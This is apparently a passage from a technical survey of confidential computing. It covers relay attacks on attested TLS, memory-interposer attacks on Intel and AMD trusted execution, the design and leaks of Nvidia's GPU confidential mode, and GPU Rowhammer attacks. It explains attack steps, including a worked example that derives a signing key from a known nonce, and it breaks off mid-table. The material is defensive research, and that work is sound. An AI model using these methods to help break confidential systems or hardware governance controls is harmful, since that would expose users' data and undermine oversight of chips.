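The relay attack is more serious the easier it is to steal the temporary key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes tying attestation to the organisation that owns the machine, assumes that an attacker would need physical access to steal the key. Under that assumption, a customer who knows that a trustworthy organisation runs the machine is safe from both diversion and relay attacks.

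That assumption looks too optimistic. CacheWarp and StackWarp recovered private keys from confidential virtual machines without physical access, though AMD has since fixed the flaws they used. A bug in the virtual machine's software or poor random numbers could also leak the key. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could report success while returning numbers that were not random enough. They do not claim that it broke any particular attested TLS product. BadFuse weakens the same assumption for diversion attacks because it obtains attestation keys using only software.

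Sardar recommends attestation after the handshake. The server then includes in its report a value that both sides calculate from the connection's shared secrets. In a relay attack, the hospital has one connection with the attacker, and the attacker has another with the genuine machine. These connections have different secrets, so the value in the genuine machine's report does not match the one the hospital calculates.

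An attacker with a stolen attestation key could still sign a report with the right value. But if the server uses an ordinary certificate during the handshake, the attacker would also have to steal or forge that certificate's key to impersonate the cloud company. Sardar knows of no attacks on this approach, but in July 2026 researchers were still working on a formal proof that it is secure.

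## What changes when the attacker can touch the hardware?

Nearly all the attacks so far work in software, and vendors don't claim to protect against attackers who connect equipment to a running machine. Physical attacks still matter for governance features, which let an outside party verify, limit or disable a chip's use, because the chip's owner may be the attacker.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment for TEE.fail, a physical attack on TEEs, and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Companies that built products on TEEs used to argue that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed how to work out an enclave's memory access patterns from the unencrypted addresses on the bus. Lee and colleagues put the cost of such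 a setup at around $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues.

TEE.fail is one of four attacks, published between September 2025 and September 2026, that use an interposer to exploit two weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory.

### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Memory encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. CipherLeaks exploited this by reading ciphertext from the hypervisor. AMD and Intel can now block that access, but an attacker can still read the ciphertext with an interposer on the memory bus.

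A simplified example shows how this can expose a signing key. In a common type of digital signature, the program picks a new secret number k for each signature. It looks up k a few bits at a time in a table whose contents anyone can calculate. Suppose it uses two bits at a time, so the table has four entries, and the attacker has learned that the entries for 00, 01, 10 and 11 appear in memory as the ciphertexts A, B, C and D. If the attacker sees B, A, D during a signature, k is 010011 in binary, which is 19.

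The signature itself consists of two numbers, r and s. With h as the hash of the message, d as the private key and n as a public number, they satisfy

s · k = h + r · d (mod n)

Suppose n = 23, h = 5, r = 4, s = 9 and k = 19. Then s × k − h = 9 × 19 − 5 = 166, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. The private key is 7, because multiplying it by r gives 28, which also leaves a remainder of 5. Real keys are far too long to guess, but anyone who knows k can calculate the private key from a single signature. As with CipherLeaks, constant-time code does not prevent this attack.

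The original SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. It protected at most a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers may have to encrypt terabytes, and this method slows them down considerably at that size.

### Old data still decrypts

The second weakness is that the processor cannot check whether encrypted data is current, a property known as freshness. Suppose the hospital's virtual machine stores "access allowed" for a doctor, encrypted as X. When the doctor leaves, the program writes "access blocked", encrypted as Y. If an interposer discards Y, X stays in memory. The processor later decrypts X correctly, and the program lets the doctor in.

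An authentication code stored with the data would not reveal this, because the code for X is still correct. The processor would also need a trustworthy record of which version is the latest.

Intel considered replay when it designed the links between processors in the same server. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) recommends protecting those links against eavesdropping, tampering and replay using encryption with a counter and an integrity check. Two processors only have to count the messages they exchange, but to protect memory against replay, the processor would need a counter for each location and would have to protect the counters as well.

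### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap and Battering RAM, both from September 2025, attack servers with DDR4, the older generation of server memory. WireTap is a passive attack that only records traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer made from second-hand electronics for under $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers slowed the memory traffic enough to record it, took control of an SGX enclave and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

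With that key, an attacker could join the blockchain networks Phala and Secret Network using a computer that appeared to protect its data but did not. Secret Network responded by suspending new machines and accepting only machines on a trusted list.

Battering RAM actively changes where memory accesses go. The same team's earlier attack on AMD processors, BadRAM (2024), needed about $10 of equipment. Firmware can now check for BadRAM at start-up by testing whether two addresses lead to the same memory location. Battering RAM's interposer, which KU Leuven says cost less than €50, behaves normally during this check. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

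Physical access lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that this breaks both SGX and SEV-SNP. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that on AMD, an attacker can get around the attestation measurement by replaying the saved state of another confidential virtual machine.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, the WireTap team extended its method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

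Chuang and colleagues needed control of the operating system as well as physical access. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which gives 16 channels, and the interposer could observe only one. They modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced that data out of the caches and paused the protected code at the right moments.

The researchers then attacked the Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. They extracted its signing key from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date, which let them certify their own attestation keys and forge any SGX or TDX report. On BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, a dishonest operator could use forged reports to read confidential transactions and trade ahead of them.

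On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine, even with ciphertext hiding turned on. These keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine, and the researchers did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

### A genuine report from another computer's GPU

TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs, although the researchers did not extract any key from a GPU. A customer who wants to run an AI model privately has to check both the virtual machine on the main processor and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's attestation with their stolen Intel key and passed the GPU check with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

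The researchers tested two applications built with dstack, a tool for running software in TDX virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE, because Nvidia's reports did not identify which virtual machine was using the GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs that offer Nvidia's confidential computing.

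The GPU's report and signature were both authentic. A regulator relying on such a report would learn that a real GPU somewhere was in the expected state, but not whether that GPU was doing the work in question.

### DDRop

DDR5 transmits commands differently from DDR4, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) discards writes instead. Its interposer causes an error in a write command and blocks the signal that would report the error. The memory module ignores the command, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

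The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device when ordered for ten, not counting development and assembly. DDRop works at full memory speed, while TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice. The researchers published DDRop's designs and firmware.

On TDX, DDRop corrupts the tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses. The TDX module encrypts these tables and fills each new page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps older ciphertext that the attacker has prepared, which decrypts to entries of the attacker's choice. The attack works every time and lets a virtual machine that the attacker controls reach any physical address in memory.

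From there, the attacker can turn on debugging for another customer's virtual machine. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, as in Fabricked. The host can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original setting, so the victim sees no sign of tampering.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers showed this only in TDX's default mode. The authentication codes described in Intel's white paper belong to an optional, stronger mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this mode would stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine. A backdoored virtual machine could therefore still pass attestation as a trusted one.

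On SEV-SNP, DDRop can also make a protected virtual machine keep using old data, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | None reported |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected SGX memory | Bypassed attestation measurement |
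| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation keys | Signing keys from a virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Victim's memory and forged measurement on TDX | Virtual machine uses old data |

### One machine or many

With DDRop, an attacker can read another customer's data only on the server that has the interposer. That server must also run the virtual machine with the forged measurement and sign its report. The attacker can deceive any customer whose traffic they divert to that server, but they cannot produce reports for machines that do not exist.

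An attacker can use the keys from WireTap and TEE.fail, like those from Foreshadow, to sign reports on any computer. None of the four attacks can begin over a network, but an attacker who has stolen a key can use it to deceive customers remotely.

Recovery is also harder than after a software attack. Intel has indicated that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so an attacker could steal a replacement key in the same way.

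An attacker with physical access to one machine can sometimes expose a whole system, even without an attestation key. Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this.

### Should vendors exclude physical attacks?

Intel told Goodin that fully protecting memory would significantly raise the cost of running a server. AMD replied that modern data centres have several layers of security beyond SEV-SNP. Nvidia said that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs, but TEE.fail had broken TDX, so Nvidia's answer depends mainly on the physical controls.

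Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion on similar grounds. They argue that SEV-SNP is designed to stop software attacks and that stopping an interposer would require a much more expensive design, so they leave physical security to whoever houses the server. *Two-Way Confidential VMs* adds that TEE.fail and Battering RAM require the host's owner to be malicious "at an organizational level", because breaking into the host's software is not enough.

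The second argument does not account for dishonest employees. An attacker using DDRop needs one brief visit to install the interposer and can run the rest of the attack in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician or contractor could install it, that someone could plant it before delivery, or that a government could demand access. Shen and Qin note that attacks on memory generally require less of an attacker than fault injection.

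Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, but customers often cannot tell whether their server is in one of them. Daniel Genkin, a TEE.fail researcher, told Goodin that a user cannot distinguish a reputable facility from "an attacker's basement". Some blockchain services have started to verify a machine's location or to accept only specific processors.

Vendors and their customers have also made misleading claims about the protection. Nvidia claimed that its TEE protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Anthropic wrote that the enclaves it was considering for private chats include protections against physical attacks. Goodin found more than a dozen other organisations that had made similarly confusing or false claims.

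Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a hospital that knows who houses its server and trusts them to guard it. It is much less defensible for governance features, because the people guarding the chip may work for the party under scrutiny. Proof that the chip is in that party's data centre does not help.

Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building physical protection into the back of the silicon, apparently for its Versal Gen 2 programmable chips and not its server processors. This protection alone would not stop an interposer, which intercepts data after it has left the chip.

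## How does Nvidia's GPU confidential computing work, and where does it leak?

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the main processor and its memory, but large AI models run on GPUs. If the virtual machine used an ordinary GPU, the host could read the model's weights and the users' data as soon as they reached the GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, therefore describes GPU protection as hard to do without for large models. Nvidia introduced a confidential computing mode in 2023 with the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation.

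### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

A GPU depends on a driver, a program on the main processor that starts the GPU, loads its code and sends it data. On an ordinary server, the driver runs in an operating system that the host can control. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025, presented at MLSys 2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed how the mode works from Nvidia's patents, its open-source drivers and their own experiments. They point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives them, and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection too. For example, a host that read the virtual machine's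 memory with Fabricked or DDRop could also find the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU.

A GPU needs a protected mode of this kind because it has to compute on unencrypted data. Disks and network cards don't need one, because the virtual machine can encrypt data before sending it to them, and they can store or transmit it without decrypting it.

Nvidia's threat model covers a host that controls all the software outside the virtual machine, records or alters traffic to the GPU, or installs different firmware on it. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also lists protection against interposers on "PCIe and DDR memory" as a goal. Nvidia encrypts traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. The server's DDR memory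 relies on encryption from AMD or Intel. TEE.fail got around that encryption two months after the white paper came out.

### One batch of images, from the virtual machine to the GPU and back

Suppose the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine with an H100 and wants an AI model to analyse a batch of X-ray images. The images start in the virtual machine's private memory, which the GPU cannot access. The steps below combine Nertney and Mandakolathur's description with details from Gu and colleagues, who had to infer part of the route because some of Nvidia's software is closed:

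1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the images with a session key, a temporary key that it shares only with the GPU. It also adds an authentication code to reveal any changes.
2. It places the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host and the GPU can both read.
3. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The GPU checks the authentication code, decrypts the images and stores them in its compute protected region, the part of its memory that the host cannot read.
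5. The GPU's cores analyse the images. The hardware stops them from writing anything to unprotected memory.
6. A copy engine encrypts the results with a different key and puts them in a staging buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts them.

The encryption also uses a number that changes with every message, so sending the same image twice produces different ciphertext. Each side keeps its own count of the messages. If an attacker records the seventh message and sends it again, the GPU tries to decrypt it as the eighth, and the authentication code does not match. Traffic to the GPU therefore avoids the two weaknesses that interposers exploited in server memory, repeated ciphertext and replay.

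The H100 keeps data unencrypted in its own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues think that probing the connections inside the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The newer RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has external memory chips, and NVIDIA (2025) states that the GPU encrypts traffic to them.

Encrypting and copying the data takes time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays about 21 percent longer with the language model Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 percent longer with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

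### Processors, keys and certificates inside the GPU

The H100 divides the security work among several small processors and data-moving units.

| Component | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on session keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, signs attestation reports, checks commands and erases memory |
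| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, encrypting and decrypting them |

Even this division of work is partly inferred. Nvidia said in a talk that the FSP handles attestation and sets up the confidential mode, but its patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not matter for security, because customers must trust both processors anyway.

The GPU starts these processors in a fixed order to prevent anyone from loading altered firmware. The FSP's permanent boot code checks the FSP's firmware, and on some systems a separate chip also checks it. The driver then supplies the GSP's firmware, which the FSP runs only if it has a valid Nvidia signature. SEC2 starts after the GSP.

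Once the GSP is running, it and the driver agree on a master secret and derive 44 session keys from it. The GSP and SEC2 have six each, and the other 32 belong to the H100's eight logical copy engines. Each engine has separate keys for ordinary programs and the operating system, and for each direction of traffic. In an outside test on Google Cloud, CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found that the driver's key store had room for 112 keys and that the same 44 were in use.

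The virtual machine must also check that it is connected to a genuine Nvidia GPU. It does this with a chain of five certificates, each of which vouches for the next:

1. Nvidia's root certificate.
2. A certificate for the GPU model.
3. A certificate for the Nvidia authority that registers individual chips.
4. The device identity certificate, which belongs to one GPU and matches a key fused into it at manufacture.
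5. The attestation certificate, which matches the key that signs the GPU's attestation reports.

The driver supplies the first three certificates, so the verification software substitutes its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should give a different key, as Shen and Qin suggested for AMD. But an attacker who extracted the GPU's fused identity key could use it to certify their own attestation key.

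The attestation report contains 64 measurement records, which the verification software compares with values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. If they match, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready, and the GPU will then run programs. The match shows that the GPU is in a state Nvidia approves, but it doesn't show which virtual machine is using the GPU. TEE.fail exploited this gap.

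### What the firewall hides

A GPU's control registers are small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Normally the host can read and change many of them over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this access and all host access to protected GPU memory. Nvidia leaves some registers open so the host can still manage the GPU.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential computing off and then on.

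| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78 percent figure makes the firewall look more effective than the scan can show, because most fields revealed nothing even with the mode off. The number of fields with readable values is more informative. It fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is still a reduction of more than 99 percent.

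The scan cannot show whether the remaining 1,042 fields are dangerous. Nvidia does not publish what most of its registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why these fields have to stay open. A zero can mean either that the firewall hid a value or that the field was empty. The researchers only read the registers, so their figures do not show which ones the host can change.

The host could also try to reach the GPU through the server's management controller, the small computer that PMFault used to attack SGX. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential mode, the GPU gives the controller only basic information about its health. The mode also disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but attestation then fails, so a customer who checks the attestation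 will notice.

### Six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU

Besides transferring images and model weights, the driver sends commands, receives error messages and tracks which tasks the GPU has finished. These kinds of traffic already used different mechanisms when Nvidia added encryption, so it had to secure each of them separately.

Gu and colleagues identified six data paths. They assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100s. To see what was protected on each path, they modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record traffic and inspected the shared memory from the host.

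| Data path | What they found exposed |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Unencrypted information about each command; queue positions the host can change |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | A buffer position that changes when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Unprotected queue and completion signals on one set-up channel |
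| Memory erasure | Readable commands and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs | Unknown |

The driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GSP and reading its replies. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the header readable, including a sequence number and the number of queue slots the command fills. When a command needs more than one slot, an observer can guess its type with high accuracy.

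The driver's and GSP's read and write positions in the queue are also unprotected. By changing them, the host might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, although it could not forge a command without the session key. Gu and colleagues observed the exposed information directly but did not report carrying out this attack. They recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions too.

**Memory transfers through the GSP.** The driver uses the GSP to move small amounts of data in and out of protected memory. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the command queue could use this to tell large transfers from small ones, even though it cannot read the contents. Nvidia could make all transfers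 take the same time or add random delays.

**Reports of memory faults.** When a program uses an invalid memory address, the GPU encrypts a description of the fault and sends it to the driver. The researchers triggered such faults and found only one leak. The firewall leaves open a register that holds the current write position in the buffer for these reports. This position changes whenever the GPU adds a report, so the host can see when a fault occurs. The researchers rate the risk as low because faults are rare.

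Unified memory lets programs treat the server's memory and the GPU's memory as one, while a driver moves data between them as needed. To protect these transfers, the driver first uses a channel to SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of secure channels. It signs the commands on the SEC2 channel but does not encrypt them, which does little harm because they contain no secrets.

However, the pointers that tell SEC2 where to find its next commands are neither signed nor encrypted. The host could point SEC2 to the host's own commands, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature. Gu and colleagues found no such gap in the 16 pairs of channels that handle the later work, where important data are encrypted or stay in protected GPU memory.

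**Memory erasure.** SEC2 erases GPU memory before another program can use it. The driver signs the erase commands without encrypting them, so the host can see when an erasure happens but cannot alter the commands. SEC2 then uses an unprotected signal to report that it has finished. A host that faked this signal might convince the driver that SEC2 had erased memory that still held data, though the study did not test this. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, and the researchers do not know why Nvidia designed it this way.

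CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general-purpose programs on its GPUs, handles the model weights, users' data and program code through closed-source software. The researchers could see this software obtain session keys and call an encryption library, but they could not follow the data from there. They therefore describe how Nvidia ought to protect the data path and leave its actual security as unknown.

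### How serious are the leaks?

Gu and colleagues found that the host can observe some of what the GPU is doing and may be able to disrupt it. They do not report reading any model weights, user data or session keys. They disclosed their findings to Nvidia.

Information about commands and timing can still be useful to an attacker. TDXRay reconstructed people's prompts from a record of which memory a program used, without decrypting any of it. The IBM and Ohio State study did not try anything similar with the GPU's command headers, so it is unclear how much an attacker could learn from them. Researchers sometimes assume stronger protection than Gu and colleagues found. For example, *OTRO*, which proposes a defence against tokenizer leaks, assumes that the system encrypts and authenticates all traffic between the processor and the GPU.

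The study is also weak evidence that the weights are safe, because the researchers could not assess the path that carries them. Nvidia says it encrypts this traffic, and the calls to the encryption library fit that claim. But the researchers could have missed a mistake in the closed software, such as leaving one type of data unencrypted.

### What outsiders cannot check

Gu and colleagues worked around Nvidia's secrecy by observing the open-source drivers, but this method cannot show what happens inside the GPU, whose firmware is closed. Nvidia's white papers name the security processors without fully explaining them. Its patents contain more detail, but their broad legal language can cover several designs.

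CENSUS, a security company, encountered similar limits when it tested an H100 with Intel TDX in an early-access version of Google's service. Attestation worked for the processor and the GPU separately, but Intel's service for attesting both together did not work on Google Cloud, so the testers had to link the two checks themselves. They included the hash of the server's certificate in the TDX attestation, then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection secured with the same certificate.

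The GPU's report confirms which firmware the GPU is running but does not show that the driver is trustworthy. A malicious driver could interfere with how session keys are agreed, and the GPU would still produce a valid report. The hospital therefore has to verify the driver through the virtual machine's own attestation. A measurement taken only at launch may not cover the driver, so CENSUS recommends tools that also check the system's files.

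The virtual machine's attestation also includes components that customers cannot inspect. CENSUS could not rebuild Intel's TDX module from source to confirm its measurement, and Google did not publish the source code of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Customers can check that both components match their expected values, but they have to trust Intel and Google that the software is secure.

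A governance feature that relied on GPU attestation would have the same limitation. A regulator could confirm that a chip was running Nvidia's approved firmware, but would have to rely on Nvidia's assurance that the firmware did what the regulator expected.

### What changes with Blackwell

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper, Nvidia lets a confidential virtual machine use eight H100s together but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap that connection could read or alter the data. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic.

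The feature reached customers gradually. According to Nvidia's release notes, in August 2025 a confidential virtual machine could use only one Blackwell GPU, and Nvidia did not yet support replacing the machine's session keys while it was running. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypted the PCIe link and the NVLink connections between several GPUs.

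Blackwell is also designed to work without staging buffers. The processor first checks the GPU's identity and firmware, and the virtual machine decides whether to trust the GPU. The GPU can then access the virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts all traffic between them. An industry standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), governs this process.

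Direct access could remove the cause of several leaks that Gu and colleagues found. The driver could keep command headers, queue positions and completion signals in private memory, so Nvidia would not need to encrypt each of them separately. Direct access would not necessarily hide the timing of transfers.

Direct access also requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU more, because a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose the virtual machine's private memory as well as the data on the GPU. The current design uses staging buffers, which prevent a malicious or compromised GPU from reading that memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur count this among the design's benefits.

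Few customers can use direct access yet, because the processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux first supported PCIe encryption and device authentication in February 2026. *CVM-Store* (October 2026), a paper on secure storage, still described TDISP as not widely available commercially.

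### Attacks on other Nvidia protections in 2026

Nvidia's GPUs have protections besides the confidential mode, and researchers broke several of them in 2026. Multi-Instance GPU divides one GPU into partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) found that all the partitions share hardware that helps move memory pages between the GPU and the main processor. One customer could observe the effects of this sharing and identify, with 94 percent accuracy, which of ten programs another customer was running. The first customer could also learn about the other's work on the main processor, even when the other was not using the GPU.

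This attack works only if two customers share a GPU. The confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe assign each GPU to a single virtual machine, and CENSUS could not turn on partitioning in its confidential virtual machine. If Nvidia allows customers to share a GPU in confidential mode, it will have to address leaks of this kind.

*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, September 2026) describes how Krohn's team unlocked full computing performance and 64 gigabytes of memory on the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia sold for cryptocurrency mining. The card contains the same type of chip as the A100, a data-centre GPU from the generation before Hopper, but Nvidia had limited its speed and memory. The exploit is relevant to governance features because the cards' owners defeated a limit that the manufacturer had built in, although it was not an attack on confidential computing.

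Other researchers attacked GPU memory itself. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that one such attack, on a workstation card, gave the attacker full control of the host.

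## What flaws have been found in GPU firmware, drivers and memory?

GPUThor is one of five attacks, published between July 2025 and August 2026, that corrupt a GPU's memory by accessing it very rapidly. The attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the GPU, which is the second of the five levels of access. In four of the five, that program gains control of the whole host, partly because of weaknesses in the privileged code around the GPU.

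### Privileged code around a GPU

Programs running on a GPU's cores have few rights. The driver gives each program its own range of memory addresses and stops it from accessing other programs' data. The part of Nvidia's driver that runs inside the operating system, called the kernel driver, has full rights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls a component privileged if it can do what the kernel driver can, such as access any part of the GPU's memory or send control commands.

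| Privileged code | Where it runs | Who can send it input |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Operating system | Any program allowed to use the GPU; the GPU itself, through shared memory |
| GSP firmware, which manages the GPU | GPU | The kernel driver |
| SEC2 firmware, which sets up protected memory | GPU | The kernel driver; CUDA software in ordinary programs |
| Container tools | Operating system, partly with administrator rights | Whoever supplies a container image |

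Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, while SEC2 also accepts input from the CUDA software inside ordinary programs. A malicious program can therefore reach SEC2 more directly than it can reach the GSP.

A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host's operating system with other containers. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. Cloud companies use it to run many customers' AI jobs on one machine, so a container image may come from a stranger.

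### How reading memory can change it

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Reading a cell activates its whole row, and every activation disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, bits in a neighbouring row can flip, which is known as Rowhammer. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, so the usual access checks do not prevent the flips.

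Newer memory chips detect rows that a program activates unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. They can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also access many decoy rows to hide the rows used in the attack.

Rowhammer attacks had worked on server and laptop memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated one on a GPU in *GPUHammer*. They flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that a single flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 percent to 1 percent.

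The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with five bits for the exponent. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One weight that large can dominate the model's calculations.

Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can correct any that flip. On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes 6.25 percent of the memory and slows programs by up to 10 percent. Two cloud providers that Lin, Yan and colleagues checked left ECC off by default.

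### From a flipped bit to control of the host

In April 2026, three teams published attacks that took over the host: *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues), *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) and GPUBreach. All three attack the GPU's page tables, which translate each program's virtual addresses into physical ones. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them.

In GPUBreach, the attacker flips a bit in a page table entry for their own program, so that one of the program's addresses leads to another page table instead of data. The program can then rewrite that table to give itself access to all the GPU's memory.

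The main difficulty was getting a page table next to rows that the attacker could hammer. Nvidia's driver keeps page tables in 2-megabyte regions. It puts the first region far from programs' data and places another among the data only when the first is full. Each entry takes 16 bytes and normally covers 2 megabytes of memory, so filling a region's 131,072 entries would take 256 gigabytes, but the A6000 has only 48. Lin, Yan and colleagues used unified memory to make the driver work with smaller pages, which cut the requirement to 1 gigabyte.

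With control of a GPU's memory, researchers stole secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one branch in an Nvidia math library, which reduced image models' accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero.

A GPU can also access the host's memory, so the attacker's next step is to point a page table entry at that memory. The usual defence is the IOMMU, a unit in the host that restricts which memory each device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting according to an account quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

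GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, which limits the GPU to the memory it shares with the kernel driver. The driver reads messages there that are supposed to come from the GSP, but does not check them properly. It copies as much data as a message's length field specifies into a buffer that holds 16 blocks, even if the specified length is greater. The excess overwrites addresses that the driver uses later, which lets an attacker write to the operating system's memory and gain administrator rights.

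Lin, Yan and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. These bugs do not depend on the card. The researchers could not flip real bits on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4 server card, so they simulated the flips to confirm the second half of the attack on both. Anyone who gained control of the GPU in some other way could use the same bugs.

### GPUThor and error correction

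ECC stopped all these attacks because they rarely flipped two bits close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more flips. Earlier GPU attacks had accessed decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target. Attacks on ordinary memory had long favoured the rows next to the target, but GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data, which makes it hard to access some rows more often than others. *GPUThor* prevented the merging by spreading requests over different groups of threads and different parts of the row. It also found that the memory's own defence acted only about once in 72 refresh intervals, and timed its accesses around it.

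| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Works with ECC on? | Works with IOMMU on? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Not relevant | Damaged AI model |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No | Control of the host |
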